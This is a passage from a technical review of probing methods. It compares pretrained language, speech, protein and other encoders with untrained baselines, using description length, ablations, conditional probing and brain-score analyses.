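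They didn't test untrained encoders, but their objection applies to those too. Suppose the probes on encoders A and B in the invented example both settle at 0.1 bits per token after the first 1,000 tokens. Extending the dataset to 100,000 tokens adds 9,900 bits to each code, for totals of 10,330 and 10,690. The difference is still 360 bits, but the ratio falls from 1.84 to 1.03. A ratio between a pretrained and an untrained encoder is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the dataset.

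Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the loss that counts as solving the task, ε, instead of the number of labels. This threshold underlies their measure of sample efficiency and a second measure, surplus description length, which adds up only the loss above ε:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε), summed over *i* from 1 upwards without limit,

where *L*(*i*) is the expected loss after training on *i* labels. Once the loss has fallen to ε and stays there, more data changes nothing. With ε set to 0.2 bits in the invented example, encoder A has a surplus of 180 + 30 + 20 + 0 = 230 bits. Encoder B has already accumulated 590 and its probe had not reached the target when the last block began, so its surplus is at least 590.

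On ELMo with ε = 0.1, the first LSTM layer reached the target with 237,967 examples and the second with 474,838, but the word layer never reached it. With 461 examples, no layer reached the target and the method returned only lower bounds, which indicates that the dataset is too small to draw a conclusion.

Both measures are infinite if ε is lower than any loss a probe can achieve. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw input. A probe on an untrained encoder might never reach that loss with the labels available, and the comparison would then give only a lower bound on the gap between the pretrained and untrained encoders.

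Their measures still depend on the probe. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, address this by computing an online code with several probes at once and shifting weight to whichever predicts best at each stage. In their tests on image models, the best probe changed as the amount of data grew. For an untrained encoder, switching would keep the code from being long only because the probe was too large for the early blocks or too small for the later ones.

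### What the code adds to a learning curve

The online codelength can be calculated from a plot of loss against the number of labels, but the plot can't be recovered from the codelength, because two encoders with the same codelength can have different curves. One might learn quickly and level off early, while the other starts slowly and ends at a lower loss. The online code adds a fixed rule for weighting the points on the curve and gives a single number in meaningful units.

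That rule gives little weight to very small training sets. In Voita and Titov's scheme, a single probe trained on half the data encodes the other half. Zhang and Bowman found the largest gap between pretrained and random encoders with 1% of the labels, but probes trained on 1% or less encode only a few per cent of the dataset. Repeated words also help the random encoder, because the code covers the whole training set and a probe can use a familiar word's identity to encode its label in few bits.

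Codelength also reflects a probe's confidence, unlike a curve of accuracies. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) used it to follow BERT models through 2 million steps of pretraining, with five random initialisations and nine tasks. The paper reports variational codelength as a percentage of the untrained model's. Probes on the untrained models already had F1 scores above 60% on part of speech and coreference. Part of speech approached its final score within 10,000 steps, but its codelength kept falling after that. On question answering, F1 stayed mostly near its 50% random baseline while the code became shorter. These changes are real, but they may mean only that the probe assigns better probabilities or needs weights that take fewer bits to encode.

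Separating a code into data and model parts doesn't seem to add much to the comparison. Voita and Titov calculate the model part of an online code by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the labels from the total codelength. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, did this for RoBERTa models with random weights and for others pretrained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. Total codelength fell with pretraining, mostly within the first 100 million words, but the model part was generally smallest for the random encoders because their probes had learned so little.

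A low model cost can therefore mean that a task is easy or that the probe has failed to learn it. The result also counts against Ray Choudhury and Kalra's assumption that the complexity term is the same for random and pretrained encoders and so cancels out.

The subtraction needs justification because an online code encodes only labels, not weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call the usual interpretation of the difference heuristic and prove a limited version of it. If a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of its weights. A small probe on an untrained encoder often predicts many training labels incorrectly, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

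Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final loss on new data instead. This matters when a probe memorises random labels. Suppose it memorises 1,000 labels drawn at random from four options. The online code is about 2,000 bits long, since no label helps to predict the next. The probe's final training loss is zero, so subtracting it still leaves 2,000 bits attributed to the model. Its loss on new data is still 2 bits per label, so subtracting that for all 1,000 labels gives an excess description length of zero, which is correct because the probe has learned nothing that generalises.

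### Learned knowledge or a convenient format

A code may be shorter because the vectors contain more information about the labels, or because they contain the same information in a form from which a probe learns faster. Voita and Titov note that mutual information, which doesn't depend on the form, limits how far any code can compress the labels. Within that limit, the form can greatly affect the code's length. In an example from Whitney and colleagues, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but no practical probe could learn to read it.

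Voita and Titov's experiment with Hewitt and Liang's random tags shows how much a representation's format alone can reduce description length. The online code for these tags was 302,000 bits long with ELMo's word layer, 515,000 with the first LSTM layer and 717,000 with the second. No encoder could have learned the tags in pretraining, but the word layer still allowed nearly 17-fold compression because it makes word identity easy for a probe to extract.

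With real labels, easier access to neighbouring words could shorten the code in the same way, so Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection to accuracy applies to codelength too. The scale of the vectors could also affect codelength. Dividing every vector by 100 removes no information, but a linear probe then needs weights 100 times as large, which take more bits to encode under a prior centred on zero. Researchers should therefore standardise the vectors before comparing random and pretrained encoders.

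If a pretrained encoder and an untrained one with the same architecture contain nearly the same information, a shorter code for the pretrained one means that training rearranged that information in a way that helps with the task. This is a real effect of pretraining, but the code's length doesn't show whether the useful rearrangement reflects a category such as *noun* or something that merely correlates with it. Donoway and colleagues similarly argue that, in fine-tuning, neither loss curves nor description length cleanly distinguishes bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. They also show that learning the format of an answer can produce a rapid early improvement that resembles learning the task.

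In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) treat measuring how much a representation helps with a task as the purpose of probing. They use the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability a probe gives the labels, averaged over all possible weights according to the prior. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength. They select the best probe separately for each representation, and random vectors never beat pretrained ones in their experiments. However, static fastText vectors beat BERT at predicting tense, so a richer encoder doesn't always give a shorter code.

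Their random vectors are either pure noise or one fixed vector per word type. They cite Zhang and Bowman's result as an example of the problem they have solved, and argue that random representations encode no linguistic property by construction. This is true of noise but not of an untrained LSTM, whose vectors encode the word and some information about its neighbours. Their experiments therefore don't show how often the evidence would favour a pretrained encoder over an untrained one.

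Researchers still use description length as a safeguard against misleading accuracy. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to probe for features of speech sounds because ordinary probes can do well on randomly initialised networks, and reports compression relative to the uniform code. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to probe for gender information, on the grounds that accuracy depends heavily on the probe's settings. But random ELMo compresses part-of-speech tags 38.5-fold, so a high compression score needs to be compared with an untrained encoder's as much as a high accuracy does.

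*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) adds a control task to an online code for a time-series model. According to the paper, a selective probe should compress the real labels but leave the code for the control labels about as long as the uniform code. ELMo's word layer would fail this test if the control labels were random tags, because word identity determines those tags. Whether control labels can be compressed depends on what determines them, and an untrained encoder may preserve that information.

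## Which part of a pretrained model supplies the accuracy?

The gain over an untrained encoder combines the effects of everything that pretraining changed. To measure how much each part of the model contributes, researchers use ablation, in which they randomise, remove or scramble one part, train a new probe on the result and compare the scores. A part's measured contribution depends on the state of the other parts.

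### The ladder for multilingual BERT

The basic designs can be ordered so that each adds one thing to the previous one. Acs and colleagues report results for four such designs, averaged over their 247 grammatical tasks, for mBERT and for XLM-RoBERTa, a later model for 100 languages.

| Rung | mBERT | Step | XLM-RoBERTa | Step | What the step isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 41.0 | – | 41.0 | – | – |
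| Fully random encoder | 67.0 | 26.0 | 70.1 | 29.1 | seeing the words through untrained weights |
| Random-layer encoder | 73.5 | 6.5 | 74.7 | 4.6 | pretrained embeddings |
| Pretrained model | 90.4 | 16.9 | 91.8 | 17.1 | trained contextual weights |

mBERT scores 49.4 points higher than always guessing the most frequent answer. Of that gain, 53% requires no trained weights, 13% comes from the trained embeddings, and 34% comes from the trained contextual weights.

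The 26.0-point step can't come from memorising whole words, because no target word occurs in both the training and the test data. But the two sets share word pieces, such as endings, and in 98% of the tasks the probe's input is the vector of the word's last piece.

Even the fully random encoder keeps its vocabulary of pieces, which an algorithm builds from character sequences that are frequent in real text. The vocabulary seems to matter, because XLM-RoBERTa leads mBERT by 3.1 points when all weights are random but by only 1.4 when both models are pretrained. Both use vectors of 768 numbers, but XLM-RoBERTa has 250,000 pieces and mBERT has 118,000. Adding pretrained embeddings while keeping the layers random reduces the lead to 1.2 points, which suggests that XLM-RoBERTa's advantage in the random models comes from its vocabulary. Acs and colleagues, however, cite the random-layer scores as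 evidence that it has better embeddings as well.

These comparisons leave out a network that learns from the labels alone. Acs and colleagues trained a small LSTM from scratch on each task's 2,000 labelled sentences, with characters instead of word pieces as input. It had about as many trainable weights as the probe and averaged 85.0%, which is 18.0 points above the fully random mBERT and 5.4 below the pretrained one. A network trained on only 2,000 labels can therefore achieve much of the accuracy gain that pretraining gives a frozen network. Tenney and colleagues' trained convolution suggested the same for ELMo.

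### Random layers and no layers

Acs and colleagues found that random models only match their own embedding layers, but for the random-layer encoder this is hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they probed each layer of the pretrained models separately, the embedding layer scored about 80% for mBERT and 82.2% for XLM-RoBERTa. The random-layer encoders contain these embedding layers but score only 73.5% and 74.7%.

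The probe normally takes as input a weighted sum of the embedding layer and the 12 Transformer layers and learns the weights, so in principle it could ignore the random layers and score 80%. Perhaps 2,000 examples are too few for it to learn this, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

If the figures are comparable, random layers are worse than no layers, and the choice between these baselines changes how much of the gain is attributed to the embeddings and how much to the trained layers. Suppose that a probe on mBERT's random embeddings alone scores 67%, as the reported match implies. With no layers above them, pretrained embeddings add 13 points, and the trained layers then add 10.4. With random layers above them, pretrained embeddings add 6.5 points, and replacing the random layers with trained ones adds 16.9. The total gain is 23.4 points either way.

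### Why the order of replacement matters

Even if everyone agreed to use random layers, there would be more than one way to choose the ladder's steps. Two parts of mBERT can each be random or pretrained, which makes four versions, and the ladder uses three of them.

| | Random layers | Pretrained layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 67.0 | not reported |
| Pretrained embeddings | 73.5 | 90.4 |

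The ladder adds the pretrained embeddings first and the pretrained layers second. Reversing the order would give the same shares only if the missing score, for pretrained layers with random embeddings, were 83.9 (67.0 + 16.9). That is unlikely, because mBERT's layers learned to process pretrained embeddings. If they did no better than random layers with random embeddings, the missing score would be 67.0, and all 23.4 points would come from adding the pretrained embeddings second.

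Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the score with the set *S* of parts in place, and *N* is the set of all *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / (*n* − 1 choose |*S*|), summed over all sets *S* of parts without *i*.

In the example, the embeddings get (6.5 + 23.4)/2 = 14.95 points and the layers get (16.9 + 0)/2 = 8.45. The division is now unique, but it doesn't show that most of the gain requires both parts together. Finer divisions also require many more versions of the model. Treating mBERT's embedding layer and its 12 other layers as separate parts would require 2¹³ = 8,192.

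Acs and colleagues applied the formula to the words of the sentence rather than to the parts of the model. In pretrained mBERT, the words before the target account for 24.3% of the probe's advantage over a fully masked sentence, and the words after it for 16.7%. They found no such asymmetry in the random models, so they attribute it to language rather than to the architecture. This is weak evidence, though, because the random models' probes made almost no use of context, so there was little room for an asymmetry to appear.

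### Designs that change one part

Other designs leave most of the model intact.

| Design | Compared with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | full model | everything the layers add, including plain mixing of context |
| Position vectors removed, or training text scrambled | full model | information about word order |
| Selected layers reinitialised | full model | what those layers add to the remaining ones |
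| Pretrained weights shuffled | fully random encoder | the range and spread of the weights, without their arrangement |

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, the best-known work on reinitialised layers, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) gave chosen layers of BERT new random weights, kept the word embeddings, and then fine-tuned the whole model on a labelled task. Because fine-tuning continues to train all the weights, their scores reflect how good a starting point the remaining pretrained weights are, not what a probe could read from them. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is acceptable English.

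Reinitialising any single layer had little effect, except for the first layer on acceptability. The losses from reinitialising each of the twelve layers alone add up to almost nothing, although the layers together matter a great deal. Another experiment kept every layer's pretrained weights but shuffled the order of the layers. The average result over ten random orders was not much better than with random weights. The layers' value therefore depends heavily on how they fit together, which also makes it plausible that pretrained layers would score low when placed on top of random embeddings.

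Tamkin and colleagues also probed each layer of the intact, frozen BERT. Probe accuracy was near chance for the first six layers on all three tasks, but keeping these layers and reinitialising the rest led to large gains after fine-tuning. A layer can therefore be useful to later layers even if a linear probe on it performs near chance. The early layers usually accounted for more of the improvement when the fine-tuning set was large. With only 500 examples, the pattern of improvement across layers was closer to the pattern of probe accuracy.

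These results don't carry over directly to probing, where a single reinitialised layer could do much more harm. Fine-tuning can repair the damage, but in a frozen model the later layers would have to process inputs unlike any they received in training.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting one probe's score from another's also shows only the net effect of a layer, which may lose some of the information in the embeddings while adding something new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Such a layer might mark *running* as a noun in "the running of the office" but retain nothing about *office*. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe would do worse on this layer than on the embeddings, and the difference would be negative.

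Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. If *B* is the baseline vector, φ(*X*) the vector under study and [ ; ] joins two vectors end to end, the measure is

Perf([*B*; φ(*X*)]) − Perf([*B*; **0**]).

The zero vector **0** only keeps the two inputs the same length. The layer now has to supply only what the baseline lacks.

With performance measured as negative cross-entropy, the result estimates a quantity called conditional V-information:

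*I*_V(φ(*X*) → *Y* | *B*) = *H*_V(*Y* | *B*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *B*, φ(*X*)).

Here *Y* is the property, V is the set of permitted probes, and *H*_V is the lowest expected loss that any permitted probe can reach. A network can't increase ordinary mutual information by processing its input, but it can increase V-information, because processing may put a property into a form that a permitted probe can use.

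Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, with ELMo's word layer as the baseline. The table gives the results, in bits, for the two LSTM layers.

| Property | Subtraction, first layer | Subtraction, second layer | Conditional, first layer | Conditional, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
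| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On part of speech, the second layer's deficit shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01. That layer had looked weaker largely because it had lost information still available in the word layer. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but conditional probing shows that the information not available in the embeddings lasts much deeper into the network. For names and sentiment, both methods show the same pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

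In theory, the conditional figure cannot be lower than the one from subtraction, because a probe that receives both vectors can ignore the baseline. For the first layer on sentiment, it is 0.01 bits lower, so the estimates contain errors about as large as the remaining gap between the layers on detailed tags.

The word layer is also a weak baseline for measuring what training adds. On Zhang and Bowman's supertagging task, an untrained LSTM layer improved on its own embeddings by 13.8 points. Conditional probing against the embeddings would include that kind of gain in a trained layer's score. Using an untrained encoder's vectors as the baseline *B* would remove that gain, but Hewitt and colleagues did not run that comparison.

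### Position information

Probing an untrained Transformer can show whether position information comes from the position vectors or from the architecture. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) froze a random causal Transformer without position vectors and fed it random vectors instead of words. They trained a small probe to predict each token's position in a sequence of 512. The probe's average error was lower than the 128 positions expected from always guessing the middle, and it fell as the network got deeper.

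They identify the cue as the same decline in variance that Li, Tong and colleagues measured in random attention. For vectors of *d* numbers and random weights with standard deviation σ, they derive a variance of *d*²σ⁴/*m* at position *m*. With *d* = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance falls from 0.094 at the first token to 0.0002 at the last. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every token attends to the whole sequence, so the variance is the same at every position and cannot serve as a cue.

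Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) describe another cue in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. Nearby tokens have similar vectors because their running averages share most of their terms. If the word vectors are unrelated and equally long, the averages over the first 10 and first 11 tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the first 10 and first 20. Zuo and colleagues measured how often the closer of two tokens was also the more similar one. In untrained six-layer models, this share rose from about half at the embeddings to at least 97% after one layer and stayed there. Training on tasks such as adding numbers or reversing digits weakened the pattern, reducing the share at the last layer to between 76% and 85%.

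Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained a causal model with 1.3 billion parameters and no position vectors. By the middle layer, a probe could predict a token's position about as well as in a model with learned position vectors. This alone doesn't show that the model learned anything about position, because a probe can also predict position from a causal Transformer with random weights. A test without a probe gives better evidence that the trained model uses word order. Shuffling the words before a token raised the model's average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11.

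Masked models, which predict missing words from the words on both sides, depend much more on position vectors. Haviv and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa-large without them, and its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each missing word) was 147, compared with 4.06 for the same design with learned position vectors. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that small masked models do about as well without position vectors, particularly if few words are missing, so the size of the effect depends on the model and the task.

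Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a linear probe to predict a word's position from RoBERTa's final layer. The probe explained 68% of the variance for a model pretrained on normal text, 60% for one pretrained on shuffled sentences and 3% for one pretrained without position vectors. They conclude that models trained on shuffled text retain information about natural word order. But the probe's input sentences were in their natural order, and the position vectors encode each word's position. They did not test an untrained RoBERTa, which also has position vectors. Those vectors are random, but they would probably still let a linear probe recover the position, much as Jawahar and colleagues' probes recovered sentence length from an untrained BERT.

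Scrambling the training text can separate word order from other things a model learns. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on normal sentences, on sentences with shuffled words, and on words drawn at random according to their frequency. Unlike the random words, the shuffled sentences preserve information about which words occur together. Probes on the frozen final layers gave these results on six of Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks.

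| Task | Random words | Shuffled sentences | Normal sentences | Gain from co-occurrence | Gain from word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 68.5 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 19.4 | −0.1 |
| Subject number | 71.3 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Top constituents | 61.5 | 70.9 | 78.3 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Bigram shift | 57.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 | 1.0 | 23.4 |
| Coordination inversion | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 13.9 |
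| Word content | 36.6 | 64.0 | 31.8 | 27.4 | −32.2 |

High accuracy on tense or subject number therefore requires pretraining on words in context, but the words can be shuffled. Bigram shift and coordination inversion require pretraining on normal word order. The last column probably understates how much word order contributes, because the shuffling was incomplete. Ravishankar and colleagues point out that it moved whole words, so the pieces within each word stayed in order, and that short sentences often kept some of their original word pairs.

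Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, including one pretrained without position vectors and one with random weights. The normal model scored 86.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 82.6% for the model pretrained on shuffled text, 63.4% for the one without position vectors and 65.7% for the random one. The model pretrained without position vectors did no better on this task than the random one, although its pretraining text was in normal order.

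A pretrained model also depends on the particular position vectors it was trained with. Haviv and colleagues' masked language model did just as well when trained with fixed sine and cosine vectors as with learned ones. But when Ravishankar and colleagues substituted sine and cosine vectors into an already pretrained RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, its scores fell significantly. Adding them to the RoBERTa pretrained without position vectors didn't help.

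### Shuffled weights

Pretraining also changes the overall distribution of the weights, which could affect a probe's accuracy even if the arrangement of the weights encoded nothing. To test this, a researcher can shuffle the pretrained weights, which keeps their values but puts them in random positions.

In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) applied this control to protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence. They trained linear probes on the last layer of pretrained, random and shuffled networks, with three random draws for each control. The structure scores in the table are the probes' accuracies at predicting whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither. The other scores are rank correlations between the predicted and measured properties of mutated proteins.

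| Task and network | Random | Shuffled | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, Transformer (650 million parameters) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Structure, convolutional (640 million) | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Virus viability, convolutional (76 million) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Virus viability, convolutional (640 million) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Protein binding, convolutional (640 million) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

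On structure, a probe that receives only the identity of each amino acid scores 0.49. Networks with shuffled weights do no better, so the gain from pretraining must come from the arrangement of the weights. On virus viability, shuffled weights recover three quarters of the smaller pretrained network's gain over random weights and almost half of the larger one's. A researcher who compared the pretrained networks only with random weights would have attributed all of that to learned features. On protein binding, the shuffled network does much worse than the random one, so shuffling doesn't always give a stricter baseline.

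Shuffling can also destroy properties besides learned features and simple statistics. Trained protein Transformers often concentrate their attention on a few positions, and Li, Amini and colleagues note that neither random nor shuffled weights are guaranteed to preserve this. Their controls therefore can't show whether attention must fall on the right positions or any small set would do.

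## Does an architecture carry useful structure before training?

Ablations show how much each part of a pretrained model contributes to its score, but not why some untrained encoders score much higher than others. Researchers often credit the architecture, as Conneau and colleagues did when they took their untrained LSTM's scores as a sign of useful priors. This can mean either that the network already represents a property while its weights are random, or that the architecture makes the property easier to learn, whatever the random weights represent.

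An encoder's performance before training doesn't show whether training will improve it. No attention head in Htut and colleagues' untrained BERT-large was good at linking determiners to their nouns, but pretraining produced one that found almost all of these links. The architecture lets one word attend to another, and training determines which. In contrast, Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM did better on tagging than every LSTM they had trained as an autoencoder.

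To support the first claim, a probe must do better on the untrained encoder than on simple features of the input:

architectural contribution = *A*(untrained encoder) − *A*(simple features of the input).

To test whether an untrained encoder adds useful structure, researchers can compare the accuracy of a probe trained on its outputs with that of a probe trained on simple features of the input. These features should include the identity, number and positions of the words, in vectors about as wide as the encoder's. If the two accuracies are the same, the encoder has only passed its input through.

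The second claim is about learning, so the direct test is to train several architectures on the same dataset and compare how much data each one needs. Probing untrained networks gives indirect evidence, which is useful only if, among otherwise similar architectures, those that score higher before training also learn faster or perform better after training.

### Speech and music

*Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) tested three networks for information about phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Two of the networks transcribe speech; one is a Transformer and the other is a recurrent network. The third, also recurrent, matches spoken captions to images. Both recurrent networks are built from GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. A local probe received the vector for a few milliseconds of sound and predicted the phoneme at that moment. A global probe received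 the average vector of a whole utterance and predicted which phonemes occurred in it.

With the local probe, the untrained caption-matching network scored close to the trained one at every layer. With the global probe, the trained network scored higher from the first recurrent layer onwards. Chrupała and colleagues explain that random recurrent activations average out to around zero over an utterance, which leaves the global probe little to use. They note that if they had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that training only weakly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

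The local probe did substantially better on higher layers than on lower ones in the untrained recurrent networks, but scored about the same on every layer of the untrained Transformer. Each added recurrent layer gathers more of the nearby sound, while random attention mixes in the whole utterance at once.

The rise across the recurrent layers is some evidence that the architecture helps, because the probe can decode information there that it can't decode from a single time step of input. But a phoneme usually lasts for several time steps, so any method of combining neighbouring steps should help. The recurrent layers are also much wider than the input, with 2,048 units against 39 numbers, which could help the probe too. A probe on a window of raw input would show whether the random network does more than combine nearby sound, but Chrupała and colleagues did not include one.

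The Transformer shows that flat probe performance across untrained layers predicts little about learning. Its untrained layers added nothing for the local probe, but training had a strong effect, and the trained network encoded phonemes best just before its final layers.

*Learning Music Audio Representations With Limited Data* (Plachouras, Benetos and Pauwels, 2025) compared five music models, untrained and after training on 5 to about 8,000 minutes of audio. One task was to label clips with tags such as genres and instruments. A probe with two hidden layers scored about 0.86 on two untrained convolutional networks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One network, MusiCNN, has filters designed to capture timbre and rhythm, while the other, VGG, has small general-purpose filters. Since they scored about the same, MusiCNN's musical design can't be what made the untrained scores high.

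The untrained MusiCNN did far worse with a linear probe, which means much of its score depended on the probe's ability to decode its features. Every model, trained or not, did worse at identifying a piece's musical key than a 12-number summary of how strongly each pitch class sounds.

The training curves come closer to testing how easily a model learns. A Transformer with 87 million parameters didn't improve at tagging with more data, while one with 7.2 million did better than any other model after five minutes of audio. Plachouras and colleagues think size is the more likely explanation, but the two models also had different training objectives. Since two Transformers can learn at such different rates, it is risky to attribute a model's ease of learning to its broad type of architecture.

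### Shapes and proteins

The probe can also exaggerate differences between architectures. Sanghi and Jayaraman compared four untrained networks for 3D shapes, each with an output of 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier's accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 83.9%, but a three-layer classifier's ranged only from 81.2% to 85.2%. The networks therefore differed mostly in how easily a linear classifier could use their outputs, not in how much information about the shapes those outputs retained.

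Their dataset also made the task easier, because its objects are mostly aligned in the same way. When Sanghi and Jayaraman rotated each object at random, the accuracy of the three-layer classifier on an untrained PointNet fell from about 87% to 37.5%. A PointNet trained on the rotated objects reached 61.9%. The high score on the original data thus relied on the objects' shared alignment, which the untrained network could preserve but could not make up for when it was missing.

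Proteins offer a comparison with a strong input baseline. Lu, Lu and Moses (2021), in *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function*, tested three pretrained encoders and random copies of them on 14 tasks. Each task was to predict a measurable property of a protein, such as how brightly it fluoresces, from its sequence of amino acids. The encoders differed greatly in scale:

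| Encoder | Parameters | Vector size | Training sequences | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtBert | 420 million | 1,024 | 2.1 billion | 23.5 days on 1,024 processors |
| CPCProt | 1.7 million | 512 | 32.2 million | 14 days on 2 processors |
| Bepler | 31 million | 121 | 21.8 million | 3 days on 1 processor |

The random copies performed about as well as the pretrained encoders on six sets of mutated proteins and two splits of a fluorescence dataset. Lu and colleagues also tried one-hot encoding, which records only which amino acid is at each position. It outperformed all the pretrained encoders on two other fluorescence tasks, which tested generalisation to new kinds of mutation.

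Random CPCProt did best among the random encoders and almost matched its pretrained version. Lu and colleagues tested whether any random network would do as well by building a plain one, with random layers and none of the other three encoders' special design features. It consistently did worse than the other random encoders, even though its vectors had 1,024 dimensions, twice as many as CPCProt's. So vector size alone can't explain CPCProt's lead, although it does matter. On a set of 212 enzymes, the plain network's average rank correlation rose from 0.25 with 2 dimensions to 0.75 with 16, and then only to 0.79 with 2,048. On a set of light-sensitive proteins, it rose from −0.23 with 2 dimensions to 0.48 with 512.

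Lu and colleagues suggest that CPCProt's convolutional filters help because they respond to short stretches of the sequence. This could matter even with random weights. Protein encoders usually average their vectors over all positions, and if an encoder processes each amino acid separately, the average depends only on how often each one occurs. A filter that covers several neighbours responds differently to the same mutation in different places, so the average retains some information about the mutation's location.

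This comes from the architecture, since the plain network lacks it. However, one-hot encoding keeps the location of every mutation without any network. CPCProt's design protects this information from the averaging but doesn't add knowledge of biology. The effect of pretraining also depends on the task, and it was large in Li, Amini and colleagues' test of protein structure.

### Untrained language models and brain recordings

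The most ambitious claims about architecture come from neuroscience. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested how well 43 language models predict human brain activity. They gave each model the text that people had read or heard while a scanner or electrodes on the brain recorded their activity. They then fit a linear regression to predict the recorded activity from the model's vectors, much as a probe predicts labels. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on held-out text, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings.

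The study used three datasets: brain scans of people reading short passages, electrode recordings of people reading separate sentences, and brain scans of people listening to stories. The largest GPT-2 model came close to 100% on the first two and reached 32% on the third. The same model with random weights averaged about 51% across the three. Random word vectors of the same size, with no network above them, averaged less than 15%.

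Across the 43 models, untrained and trained scores had a correlation of 0.74. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that architecture contributes substantially to the match with the brain, and speculated that the human cortex might also start with a structure that makes language quick to acquire. The 51% is evidence that untrained networks already represent something relevant. The correlation bears on the speculation about the cortex, but the models also differ in size and in how they split up words, and some shared feature of the input could raise both scores.

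*Sentence length and position.* Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets, starting with how earlier studies had divided them into training and test sets. Brain scans taken close together resemble each other because the signal changes slowly. If sentences are split at random, many test sentences have a neighbour from the same passage in the training set.

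To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It gives similar vectors to nearby moments of a passage and unrelated vectors to different passages. With randomly shuffled splits, this model predicted the passage scans better than trained GPT-2, and on the stories it explained over 100 times as much variance. They therefore kept each passage, sentence or story entirely in either the training or the test set. With that change, trained GPT-2 predicted the story data no better than a constant guess.

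They then tested what allowed untrained GPT-2 to predict the passage scans. Their comparison model had only two features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage. In the two passage experiments, these features accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance that untrained GPT-2 explained. Adding untrained GPT-2 to them did not significantly improve predictions at any point in the brain, after correction for the number of tests. On the electrode data, each word's position in its sentence alone accounted for the untrained model's score.

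A random network can encode sentence length and position in simple ways. Feghhi and colleagues summed the token vectors in each sentence. The nonlinear step in the first layer gives every token's vector a positive average, so longer sentences had larger sums. GPT-2's position vectors are random before training but the same for every passage, so sentences at the same place in different passages end up with similar sums. For a related reason, Jawahar and colleagues' probes could recover sentence length from an untrained BERT.

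By the first condition above, the architecture of untrained GPT-2 therefore contributes nothing measurable on these data. The correlation of 0.74 also becomes less informative. Sentence length, position and fixed word embeddings accounted for 81% and 90% of the variance that trained GPT-2 explained in the two passage experiments, so trained and untrained scores could rise together because both depend on these simple features.

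*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found no significant difference between an untrained LSTM and random word embeddings. It suggests that untrained models mostly capture the similarity between brain responses to the same word in the training and test data. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* extends the criticism of shuffled splits to a wide range of models and methods.

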